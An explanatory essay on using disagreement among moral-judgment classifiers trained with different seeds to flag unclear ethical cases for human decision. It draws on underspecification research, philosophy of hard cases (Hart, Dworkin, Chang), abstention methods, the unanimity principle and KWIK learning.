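# Using disagreement among models to flag unclear moral cases for human decision

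## Why models trained on the same moral judgments answer new cases differently

A machine-learning model can learn to give moral verdicts from examples. People write short descriptions of actions, other people label each action as wrong or permissible, and training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. A developer might use such a model to filter a chatbot's replies or to check what an automated agent is about to do. But nobody can label every case in advance, and the labeled examples will not settle every new one. Several models trained on the same examples may agree about all of them and still disagree about a new case. Some researchers want to use this disagreement as a sign that a person should decide the case.

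### Learning verdicts from labelled cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a widely used dataset of more than 130,000 scenarios for training models on moral judgments. In its section on everyday morality, a narrator describes something they did, and the model must predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done it. Breaking into a building counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to do it.

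Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of text. They add a final layer that turns the model's internal numbers into a probability that the action in a case is wrong. The training program then processes the labelled cases in small batches, measures how far each probability is from the label, and adjusts the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly to reduce the error. Afterwards, the developers score the model on labelled cases held back from training. The best everyday-morality score that Hendrycks and colleagues obtained in 2020 was 90.4%. The same model scored 63.4% on a harder test set, which they had filtered to remove superficial cues.

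Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut examples, so they had several workers relabel each scenario and discarded those with low agreement. For longer stories, taken from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, they required at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The Japanese dataset *JETHICS* (2025) similarly uses three or four workers to check each label and excludes cases on which they disagree. Training data selected this way contains few if any contested cases, meaning cases on which informed people give different verdicts.

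Training also involves chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing the seed changes these choices, so the run ends with different weights.

The resulting models can have the same test score but give different answers. If two models each get 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, they may agree on as few as 20% of them. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) measured actual agreement by training one language model with five random seeds on each of 13 standard tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy hardly changed between seeds, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. On a task about word meanings, they differed on about 21%.

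### The diary

Those disagreements arise on ordinary test questions, and only because the models get some of those questions wrong. Models with perfect scores can also disagree when a new case differs in kind from the old ones.

Suppose a model learns from moral judgments about disclosing private information. In every training case, either the person consented, nobody was harmed, and the label is "permissible", or the person did not consent, somebody was harmed, and the label is "wrong". In a new case, someone publishes a dead person's diary without consent and without harming anyone.

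| Case | Consent? | Harm? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases, first kind | yes | no | permissible |
| Training cases, second kind | no | yes | wrong |
| The diary | no | no | none |

In the training cases, missing consent and harm always occur together, so the labels fit several rules about what makes a disclosure wrong. One model may in effect learn that disclosure without consent is wrong, and another that harmful disclosure is wrong. Both models score 100% on any test drawn from the same kinds of case, and once a model fits every label, no training error remains to move it from one rule to the other. In the diary case, where there is no consent but also no harm, the consent model answers "wrong" and the harm model answers "permissible". If the two models differ only in their random seeds, the verdict on the diary depends on the seed, which is unrelated to the case.

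### Underspecification

Underspecification occurs when many models fit the training data and score equally well on the test but behave differently on new cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) first described the problem systematically, though statisticians had already discussed the existence of many equally good models under names such as the Rashomon effect.

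They begin with a simple model of an epidemic, which involves no neural network. An infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of ten days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of two days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. The forecast a fitting program returns can therefore depend on its starting guess, and its fit to the early data doesn't show that another guess could have produced a different forecast.

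Nobody can list the open alternatives this way for large neural networks, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for them by experiment. They trained a model many times with the same procedure, changing only some arbitrary detail, usually the random seed. They checked that the copies scored almost equally on ordinary held-out data, then gave them all stress tests, which are sets of cases designed to probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure.

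In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much. A copy's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones, so picking the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped.

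Disagreement on single pictures also rose. Two copies gave different answers to 24.5% of the ordinary photographs in a set of 113 categories, and to 50.9% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows objects from the same categories in unusual settings and positions. Some of that rise comes from the copies' low accuracy: they got only about 26% of ObjectNet right, and with 113 or more categories, two wrong copies can easily choose different wrong answers. A moral classifier with two possible verdicts has only one wrong answer for each case, so its disagreement figures will look different.

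A result on text is closer to the diary case. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. But when the sentences mentioned occupations, the models relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees. The correlation between a model's answers and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with nearly the same score on the ordinary test could therefore differ in how much they relied on the stereotype, much as models that agree on the privacy cases could differ in whether they rely on consent or harm.

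D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older concern, that the training data may mislead every model in the same way. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and an image classifier can learn to rely on the ink. If the ink predicts the label well, retraining with a new random seed is unlikely to change this. All the copies would then share the defect, and comparing them would not reveal it.

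### What later studies added

The closest experimental parallel to the diary comes from grammar. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. Every training question fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main one. The rules gave different results on the test sentences. For example, the first-verb rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the main-verb rule produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

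With 50 seeds, every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions. Their answers on cases where the two rules give different answers depended on other sentences in the training data, which the models only had to copy. When some of these sentences favoured one rule and some the other, the runs that settled scored near 100% or near 0% on those cases, because each had learned one rule or the other. Other runs never settled. When the copied sentences contained no clause in the middle of another clause, none of the 50 models learned the main-verb rule.

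That last result shows a problem with using disagreement to detect underspecification. The training questions fitted both rules, yet no seed produced a model with the correct one. Similarly, every model trained on the privacy cases might learn to judge by harm, perhaps because words about harm are easier to pick up, and the ensemble would then be unanimous about the diary. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a similar result for coding models given vague instructions. When a model attempted the same vague task ten times, all ten programs behaved alike in between 50.3% and 73.0% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. These were repeated attempts by one model rather than models trained with different seeds, but they also show that agreement does not rule out underspecification.

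Models trained on human preferences also disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's output. They trained 25 for each task and model size, varying only the seeds. On a summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two of these models had different seeds from the start of their training on text, they chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. The models also shared some mistakes. In one example, all the models shown gave a high score to a long-winded reply that missed the user's question.

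Jordan (2023) found in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that retraining a model hardly changes its true accuracy on familiar kinds of data, so no random seed is much better than another there. When an image classifier was trained 1,000 times, the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on familiar data and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Answers to individual cases can still vary, even on familiar data. For example, 36.2% of 60,000 networks classified one ordinary test picture correctly.

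The problem seems to fade partly as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger image classifier with much more pretraining. Two copies of it disagreed on 9.4% of the ordinary photographs and 25.3% of ObjectNet. Both rates are far lower than for ResNet-50, but they show the same rise. If models converge because they have learned more, there is less to flag, but if they converge on one of two rules that the labels never separated, the diary case is as unclear as before and disagreement no longer flags it.

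### Asking a person where the models disagree

The proposal is to train several models and ask a person to decide the cases where they disagree. An ensemble is a set of models that answer the same question, usually trained on the same data with different seeds. Abstention means the system gives no verdict on a case, and deferral means it also sends the case to a person to decide. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides by itself, so a system that defers 150 of 1,000 cases has 85% coverage.

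Epistemic uncertainty can be removed with more data. If the models disagree about the diary only because nobody has labelled a case of harmless disclosure without consent, labelling a few hundred such cases might end the disagreement. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data there is. If half of all raters (the people who label cases) call publishing the diary wrong and half call it permissible, more labels won't enable the system to predict what the next rater will say.

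Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal on medical images in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 copies of each of several classifiers, changing only the starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one blood cell classifier to 50% for one breast ultrasound classifier. They then built ensembles of up to ten models that answered only when all members agreed; the remaining cases would go to experts. The ensembles answered fewer cases, but a larger share of their answers was correct. Some chest X-rays, however, were misclassified by every member, and Lockfisch and colleagues warn against treating agreement as proof of correctness.

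*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) holds that when equally accurate models give sharply conflicting predictions about someone, they arguably cannot make a reliable prediction about that person, whatever their overall accuracy. For example, high average accuracy is little help to a patient whose diagnosis would have changed if the model had been trained with a different random seed. This is an argument for deferring such cases to a human for the sake of the person affected.

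The proposal's main difficulty is that moral cases may have no correct label, whereas an expert or a later test can usually supply one for a medical image. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a system should detect when people may substantially disagree about a case, and act on it. Disagreement among models is different from disagreement among people. Suppose someone finds a stranger's unsigned shopping list in a supermarket trolley and posts it online as a curiosity. Nobody consented and nobody was harmed, so the list matches the diary in the two respects that affect the models' answers. An ensemble that splits over the diary because its training data lacked such cases should split over the list as well. Yet few people would hesitate over the list, while many might over the diary. The models' disagreement alone therefore doesn't establish whether a case is morally hard or only unlike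 anything in the training data.

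## What makes a moral case unclear, and which kinds a flag could catch

A designer who wants to flag unclear moral cases must first decide what "unclear" means. Cases are unclear for different reasons, which call for different responses from the person who receives the case. Someone can look up a missing fact, but if two sisters want opposite things for their dying father, more research may not help, and they may need a fair way to decide.

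### Six kinds of unclear case

Sometimes a right answer exists but is hard to find. Suppose publishing the dead person's diary would ruin a lover it names, but nobody knows whether he is still alive. Once somebody finds out, the case may be easy to decide. A case can also be unclear because nobody has found the right argument yet, which may take years of thought. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, gives a factual example in which Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. Their beliefs are evidence about the cinema, and anyone who knows that it is closed can ignore Alice's.

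Other cases are unclear because they depend on a word with no sharp boundary. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are doubtful. Hart called the plain cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, whoever applies the rule must make "a decision which is not dictated to him", guided by some idea of what the law ought to be. Moral words such as "consent" have penumbras too. For example, it is unclear whether someone who mumbles "fine" while half asleep has consented to lending a friend the car.

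*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Lon Fuller's reply to Hart that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, yet hardly anyone would want a rule against vehicles in a park to keep it from reaching someone having a heart attack there. If Fuller was right, a flag that catches only borderline words will miss some unclear cases.

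Philosophers also disagree about what makes a boundary blurred. According to epistemicism, "vehicle" has an exact boundary that nobody can know, so the roller skates are another case with a hidden right answer. According to semantic indeterminism, the way people use the word doesn't set an exact boundary. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) matches these two accounts, and a third based on incomparability, to the ways AI researchers deal with uncertainty about values.

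Two options can also be so different that neither is better. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. The student might know exactly what each choice would bring and still be unable to rank them.

People may hold different values. In another of Robinson's examples, Emma thinks that she and Fred should give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they don't have to. Both want to keep taking holidays, but only if that is permissible, so they disagree about morality, not about what they want. Carla, who would rather ski, and Dan, who would rather snorkel, differ only in their preferences and need a compromise. It is less obvious how a system should handle Emma and Fred's disagreement. It could look for a compromise, treat their opinions as evidence of the moral truth, or apply a moral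 theory regardless of what they think. Robinson argues that the choice should depend on the moral risks.

A single person can also waver on a moral question. In *Objectivity and Truth*, Dworkin (1996) describes someone who finds abortion wicked in some moods and not in others, because different arguments seem strong at different times. The wavering might pass after a night's sleep, or it might have any of the causes above.

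Finally, a case may be unclear because no accepted consideration bears on it. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagines readers who debate questions that *David Copperfield* leaves open, and who accept an answer if it fits the story better than its denial. They can argue sensibly about whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth, but nothing in the novel bears on whether he had type A blood, so by their standard it is neither true that he did nor true that he didn't. The diary case would be morally underdetermined in a similar way if every accepted reason for privacy concerned the living, every accepted duty to the dead concerned their graves and wills, and no other accepted consideration bore on diaries.

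It can be hard to tell which kind a case belongs to, because a missing fact can look like a clash of moral theories. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot with time to enter only one of two rooms. One person lies collapsed in the room on the right. The room on the left holds either four people or nobody, with even odds. A utilitarian calculation favours the left room, where the robot would save two people on average. The duty-based theory in the example favours the person who is clearly in danger. Both theories would favour the left room if the robot knew that four people were in danger there, and the right room if it knew that the left was empty.

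### Options on a par

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that some choices stay hard even when no information is missing. Suppose someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither better. To check whether they are equally good, she adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would be better than the sorbet. But she may reasonably find that it isn't. In that case the plain pie was neither better than the sorbet, worse than it, nor equally good. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because people have authority over what tastes better to them.

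Many philosophers would call the two desserts incomparable. Chang thinks that they are comparable and "on a par", meaning that there is a real difference in value between them but it favours neither. Her account gives each relation its own fitting response:

| How two options relate | Does the difference favour one? | Is the difference more than zero? | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | yes | yes | choose the better one |
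| Equally good | no | no | pick either |
| On a par | no | yes | decide, but not by tossing a coin |
| Incomparable | no difference to assess | no difference to assess | select arbitrarily, without guidance from reasons |

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise when options are on a par and bring in a person. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a team led by Chang that is developing software to do this. One difficulty, which Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point out, is that parity, unlike equality, is not transitive. A plain pie can be on a par with a sorbet, and so can the same pie with cream, even though the pie with cream is better than the plain one. Equal scores can't represent this, because two pies that both scored the same as the sorbet would score the same as each other.

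A classifier with only the labels "wrong" and "permissible" can also miss choices between options that are on a par. If publishing the diary and keeping it private are on a par, then on most views neither is wrong, so every model in an ensemble could correctly answer "permissible" without helping the family choose. To catch such a choice, a system has to compare the options.

### Whether hard cases have right answers

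People often say that a hard case has no right answer. Dworkin challenged this first in law. Suppose a statute makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and the community is split over whether that makes it sacrilegious. Someone who thinks there is no right answer about whether the contract is valid might mean that the law has a third category. For example, a legal system could treat contracts with people aged 16 to 20 as neither valid nor invalid, and let judges choose whether to enforce them. Or they might mean that there is no third category, but that it is neither true that the contract is valid nor true that it is invalid, just as it may be neither true nor false that someone on the border of middle age is middle-aged.

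Dworkin rejects the first reading because lawyers treat "not valid" as the plain denial of "valid". He thinks the most influential argument for the second is that reasonable lawyers can still disagree when they know all the facts about what happened and what everyone intended. He replies that this argument fails unless a claim can be true only when every rational person would have to accept it. Readers of *David Copperfield* have reasons for their views about Steerforth even though they can't prove them. Similarly, he thinks the right answer about the contract is the one supported by the best justification of the settled law, judged by how much of that law it fits and how good it is as political morality. Two theories might fit equally well in a young legal system with few settled rules, but Dworkin thinks such ties are extremely rare in a developed one.

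The labels in the diary example resemble a very young legal system, which has few precedents. They cover only two kinds of case, so two rules unsurprisingly fit them equally well. The rest of what people accept about privacy, death and publishing might still favour one of the rules.

In the 1996 essay, Dworkin extends the argument to morality. Someone who finds no argument about abortion stronger than the others can say "I am uncertain" without giving a further reason. "There is no right answer" is a separate claim, and it needs its own moral reason for thinking that nothing could count decisively either way. The two claims also have different consequences. The Catholic Church holds that people who are unsure whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, because a mistake would be terrible. That argument has no force for someone convinced that the question has no answer, since they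 think there is nothing to be mistaken about.

Dworkin accepts that indeterminacy exists, but he denies that it is the default when arguments fail to convince. He thinks Picasso was a greater artist than Braque, but he refuses to rank Picasso against Beethoven or call them equal, because he thinks only rough comparisons are possible across artistic traditions. He also allows that Antigone, who had to decide whether to bury her brother, may have had no right option, though a utilitarian would have to disagree.

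Defenders of indeterminacy can try to give the reason Dworkin asks for, as Chang does with her dessert argument. Her argument is weaker for moral cases, because nobody is an authority on whether publishing a diary is wrong in the way they are on their own tastes. Someone who stays undecided after one option is slightly improved may just be failing to see the answer. Chang replies that people can still be certain enough to act on the judgment that the options aren't equal and neither is better, although she grants that this is harder when more is at stake. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that ethics experts could agree with full certainty that a choice is hard, because they agree that several ways of weighting the values are permissible. That would answer Dworkin if the experts could defend their claim about the weightings for each kind of case.

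The job of the person reviewing a flagged case depends on which of these views is right. If Dworkin is right, the reviewer is looking for an answer and can get it wrong, so extra time, arguments and a second opinion are worthwhile. In Hart's penumbra, the reviewer partly makes the rule and so needs the authority to do that. If the options are on a par, someone has to commit to one of them, and a reviewer who is a stranger to the people involved may be the wrong person to do it.

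Handing a case to a person can also change the question. Dworkin imagines that Congress orders a statue of either Picasso or Beethoven, whichever was the greater artist. If the agency finds that no ranking exists, it still has to decide what it should build, if anything, given public opinion and the likely effect on the arts. Likewise, a reviewer who receives the diary has to decide whether the system should help publish it, and leaving the request unanswered has consequences too.

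### From disagreeing models to an open moral question

It is tempting to conclude from a split ensemble that a case is morally underdetermined. That inference has several steps:

1. The models give different verdicts on the case.
2. So the training data leave the verdict open.
3. So human judgments leave the verdict open.
4. So morality leaves the verdict open.

The step from 1 to 2 fails when one of the models has learned badly. Suppose the training data contain 200 cases of reading a flatmate's diary without permission, all labelled "wrong". Nine models classify a new case of this kind as wrong, but a tenth, whose training stopped too early, classifies it as permissible. The models disagree because the tenth was poorly trained, even though the data clearly support one verdict.

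A designer could admit only models that fit all the training labels, but those models could still disagree about almost any new case. A rule can fit every past label and give any verdict on the new case, for instance by making an exception for it. Whether the labels settle a case therefore depends on which rules count as reasonable, and someone has to decide that.

The shopping list from the supermarket trolley is a counterexample to the step from 2 to 3, because models may disagree about it even though few people would find it difficult. Training data contain only the judgments somebody collected, which are a small part of the judgments people would make if asked.

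Slavery is a counterexample to the step from 3 to 4. Dworkin suggests that slavery may be unjust regardless of people's beliefs or conventions. If so, one side in a society divided over slavery was wrong, and the question was not open. Someone who believes that morality is whatever a society accepts would reject this example, but that theory is itself contested, and disagreement among models is not evidence for it.

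The steps are more plausible as evidence than as proof, and the evidence weakens at each one. Suppose an ensemble flags 100 cases. To use invented numbers, the data leave the verdict open in 80 of them, people are divided over 40 of those, and 8 of those 40 are morally underdetermined. Telling reviewers that flagged cases have no right answer could then be wrong for as many as 92 of the 100.

Wang sketches a different kind of ensemble, designed so that disagreement would have a moral meaning. Each member gives slightly different weights to the same objectives, and each set of weights is a permissible way to balance them. Suppose someone is choosing between trips to Lisbon and Barcelona. Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 4 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 5 and 8. A member that gives cost 60% of the weight prefers Lisbon, by 6.4 to 6.2. A member that weights the two equally prefers Barcelona,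 by 6.5 to 6. If Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper and its cost score rises to 8.5, they still disagree. If the score rises to 10, both choose Lisbon.

Wang has not tested whether the approach would work in practice. It also requires someone to decide beforehand which weights are permissible, which is a moral judgment. Nobody makes such a judgment when choosing random seeds, so disagreement between models with different seeds doesn't show that both verdicts are permissible.

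### When the models agree

Agreement among models doesn't show that a case is settled either. Several rules may fit the labels, and the models may all happen to learn the same one, as with the diary.

Even when the training data lead every model to the same verdict, people may disagree about it. Suppose 60% of raters call a certain kind of lie wrong, 40% call it permissible, and the developer keeps only the majority label. Every model may then learn to answer "wrong", and the ensemble would not flag the case even though people are divided on it. Raters who all agree may still share a prejudice. Models trained on the verdicts of a society that accepted slavery could all accept it too.

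Another kind of unclear case is shared doubt, where every model puts the probability that an act is wrong near 50%. Because the models agree with one another, measuring the spread between them would miss these cases. A designer could instead flag them by measuring each model's entropy, which is how evenly it divides its probability between the answers. But Wang objects that high entropy can't identify a hard choice, because it can also occur when the options are equally good or when the model is merely uncertain about them.

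### Withholding a verdict and judging that there is none

Philosophers say that someone suspends judgment when they consider a question and commit to none of its answers. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, compares this with abstention in classifiers and distinguishes two reasons for it. A classifier of dog breeds should abstain on a picture of a cat because the picture is unlike anything it has learned to classify. It should also abstain on a dog with the size of a retriever and the coat of a Labrador, because the evidence supports both breeds.

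In Schuster's view, the cat gives the system a positive reason to abstain, while with the dog it abstains only because it lacks sufficient reason for either answer. The shopping list is like the cat, and the half-asleep "fine" is more like the dog. The models in an ensemble can disagree over both kinds of case, so researchers need further experiments to tell them apart.

Schuster also draws on a distinction made by the philosophers Ferrari and Incurvati. A mathematician may suspend judgment on a statement because she can't tell whether it is true, or because she has concluded that it is neither true nor false. Ferrari and Incurvati suggest that the second may not be suspension at all. Once "indeterminate" is an available answer, choosing it answers the question. Dworkin's argument has the same consequence, since anyone who answers "indeterminate" needs a reason.

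Developers can train a model to abstain in ways that roughly match these two attitudes. In one method, people label some training examples "abstain", and the model learns that label as if it were a third verdict. Schuster compares this to judging a case indeterminate. The method requires a lot of labelling, and people often can't tell in advance which examples will be difficult for a machine.

Another method uses no examples with that label. Training gives the model a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and, say, 0.2 for abstaining, so the model does best by abstaining whenever its most likely answer has less than an 80% chance of being right. This training doesn't teach the model that a case has no answer.

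A disagreement flag usually works differently from both. The models first answer the moral question, and a separate rule then checks whether their answers are close enough. Schuster thinks systems with a separate check resemble suspended judgment less well, because the abstention responds to a different question. The models answer whether publishing the diary was wrong, while the check tests only whether their answer is certain enough. This is arguably an advantage for moral cases, because a message such as "the models disagree, so please decide" does not imply that the moral question has no answer, and disagreement alone would not support that conclusion.

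### What a designer can ask of a flag

Some flagged cases can't wait for a person to decide. Wang notes that a self-driving car would be useless and dangerous if it handed every hard choice to its driver. The firefighting robot has about five minutes before its human colleagues arrive, so it might have to combine the moral theories itself. One common method multiplies each theory's score for an action by the system's confidence in that theory and adds up the results.

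Szabo and colleagues show how weighting each theory's scores by confidence can go wrong. They give the robot 99% confidence in utilitarianism, which scores the left room at −1 and the right room at −2, and 1% confidence in the duty-based theory, which scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right because of a theory in which it has only 1% confidence. Szabo and colleagues propose using a weighted median instead, which would send the robot left. Requiring all the theories to agree before the robot acts would have a similar fault, because one improbable theory could force it to defer.

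Where a person can decide in time, designers should judge the flag differently for different kinds of unclear case. If hard cases have right answers, the flagged cases should contain more of the system's mistakes than the unflagged ones. The best test is to compare the system's verdicts with those careful people reach after they have had time to think and argue, since their first reactions may also be mistaken.

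For vague words such as "vehicle", a designer can require that the flag pick out borderline cases like roller skates but not clear ones like cars, and can check this by asking ordinary speakers how they use the word. For contested cases, the flag should pick out those on which informed people disagree. To test whether it catches individual hesitation, researchers would have to ask the same person more than once.

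To test whether two options are on a par, the designer can improve one slightly and see whether the models still disagree. Continued disagreement is some evidence of parity, but poorly trained models might also keep disagreeing.

A flag can only suggest which cases might be morally underdetermined. Someone would then have to argue, on moral grounds, that no accepted consideration settles the case.

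## Abstaining unless every consistent model agrees

An ensemble contains only the models that someone trained. A stricter method considers every rule that fits the labels, answers a new case only if all of them agree, and otherwise asks a person. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) called this the unanimity principle in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that follows it never gives a wrong answer.

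### The guarantee and its proof

Khani and colleagues wanted question-answering systems that reply "don't know" whenever they might be wrong. A wrong answer about how many painkillers to take, for example, is worse than no answer.

The designer chooses a family of rules for the system to consider. The proof assumes that this family contains the true rule, which gives the correct answer in every case, and that all the training labels are correct. The consistent set contains every rule in the family that matches all the labels. A case is safe if all the rules in this set give the same answer, and the system answers only safe cases.

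Since the labels are correct, the true rule matches all of them and so belongs to the consistent set. On a safe case, every rule in that set, including the true one, gives the same answer, so that answer is correct.

The proof does not require new cases to resemble the old ones. Someone who picked awkward cases could make the system abstain more often but could not make it err. No other method with the same guarantee can answer more cases, because when two consistent rules disagree about a case, either might be the true one, so any answer might be wrong.

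### Checking infinitely many rules with two

The consistent set can be infinite, so a program can't try every rule in it. Khani and colleagues found a shortcut for semantic parsing, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. Their rules are tables showing how many times each word contributes each query term.

Suppose the training examples are "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", each with its correct query terms. Many tables fit these examples, because they don't show which word produces which term. But all of the tables agree about "area of Ohio". Removing "cities in Iowa" from "cities in Ohio" and adding "area of Iowa" leaves the words "area of Ohio", and the same arithmetic on the query terms gives the answer.

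To check any question, the program first allows fractions in the tables. The consistent tables then form a convex shape, so any blend of two consistent tables is also consistent. The program picks one table from the interior of this shape and another at random from a small ball around it. If all consistent tables agree on the question, these two do as well. If they don't all agree, the tables that match the first one's answer form a slice through the ball with no thickness, and a random point has zero probability of landing on it. So if the two tables agree, the whole set agrees with probability 1. Allowing fractions adds tables to the consistent set, which can make the system abstain more often but doesn't introduce wrong answers.

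This doesn't work for two neural networks trained with different seeds. The networks that fit a set of labels don't form a convex set, and training doesn't sample them evenly. A neural ensemble is also only a small sample of those networks. In the grammar experiment by Qin and colleagues, networks trained with 50 different seeds could all fail to learn the correct rule.

Khani and colleagues tested their method on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. Every answer the system gave was correct, and it produced complete queries for 59% of the test questions. The best ordinary system at the time reached 91.1% without any guarantee. The proof's assumptions don't strictly hold for real questions, so the absence of errors was an experimental result that the proof didn't guarantee. They suggest using the method as a first filter in critical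 applications and leaving the abstentions to people.

### The diary under four rules

The diary example is small enough to list the whole consistent set. It has two yes-or-no features, consent and harm, so there are four kinds of case. The training labels fix the verdict on two of them. Each of the other two could receive either verdict, so the consistent set contains four rules.

| A disclosure is wrong if there is... | Consent, no harm (training) | No consent, harm (training) | No consent, no harm (the diary) | Consent and harm |
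|---|---|---|---|---|
| no consent | permissible | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| harm | permissible | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| either | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| both | permissible | wrong | permissible | permissible |

The rules split two to two on the diary case, so the system refers the case to the reviewer. If the reviewer answers "wrong", the system removes the "harm" and "both" rules.

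Next, a man consents to a newspaper printing his medical history, and he loses his job because of it. This is permissible under the "no consent" rule and wrong under the "either" rule, so the system asks the reviewer again. It would also have asked if the reviewer had called the diary permissible, because the "harm" and "both" rules disagree about the medical history too. After the second answer only one rule is left, so the system stops asking.

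The verdict on the diary didn't help with the medical history because the family contained every possible rule about consent and harm. A designer could instead allow only the two simplest rules, "no consent" and "harm". If the reviewer then called the diary wrong, only the "no consent" rule would remain, and the system would approve the medical history without asking. This saves the reviewer a question, but if the true rule is "either", the approval is a mistake that the system can't flag. A smaller family lets the system answer more cases but requires a stronger assumption about what the true rule could be.

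### A game with a limit on questions

A system that always answered "don't know" would never be wrong, so a useful definition also has to limit how often it can give that answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) includes such a limit in its definition of KWIK learning, which is named after the initials of the title.

They describe it as a game in which an opponent secretly picks the true rule from a known family, then presents cases one at a time, in whatever order is hardest for the learner. For each case, the learner outputs either an answer or "I don't know". If an answer is further from the truth than a set tolerance, ε, the learner loses. After an "I don't know", it sees the correct answer, or a noisy version of it. A KWIK learner must keep its chance of losing below a set level, δ, and must output "I don't know" no more than a fixed number of times over the whole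 game.

The tolerance is useful when the answer is a number. If 60% of raters would call an act wrong and ε is 0.05, any prediction from 55% to 65% is good enough.

The unanimity principle meets this definition when the family is finite and the labels contain no errors. The learner requests a label only when the remaining rules disagree, so each label removes at least one of them. A family of four rules therefore needs at most three labels. The diary example needed two because each label removed half of the remaining rules.

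Li and colleagues describe a bar where one customer starts fights whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner doesn't know who either person is and wants to predict which groups will fight. Ten customers can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so 89 questions are always enough.

Some simple families need far more questions. Suppose an act is wrong only if it has every feature on an unknown list, drawn from n possible features. A learner that can guess will make at most n + 1 mistakes if it answers "not wrong" whenever it is unsure. A KWIK learner can't guess, and the number of questions it may need grows like 2 to the power n/2. For 40 features, that is about a million questions, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the learner that guesses. Moral rules often take this form. For instance, a lie might count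 as fraud only if it is deliberate, someone relies on it, and that person loses money.

### How coverage grows with data

Developers more often start with a batch of labelled cases and want to know how much the system will be able to answer afterwards. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked this out for the unanimity principle, under the name "consistent selective strategy". They assume that the labels are correct, that the family contains the true rule, and that the training cases and the new cases are random draws from the same source. With m labelled cases and a finite family, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

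coverage ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

where N is the number of rules in the family or the number of possible kinds of case, whichever is smaller.

For the privacy cases, N is 4. With δ at 0.05, a hundred labelled cases guarantee coverage of at least 94%, and a thousand guarantee at least 99.4%. Coverage is high because the rules can disagree only about a kind of case that has no label yet, and a kind that never turned up in a thousand random draws is probably rare.

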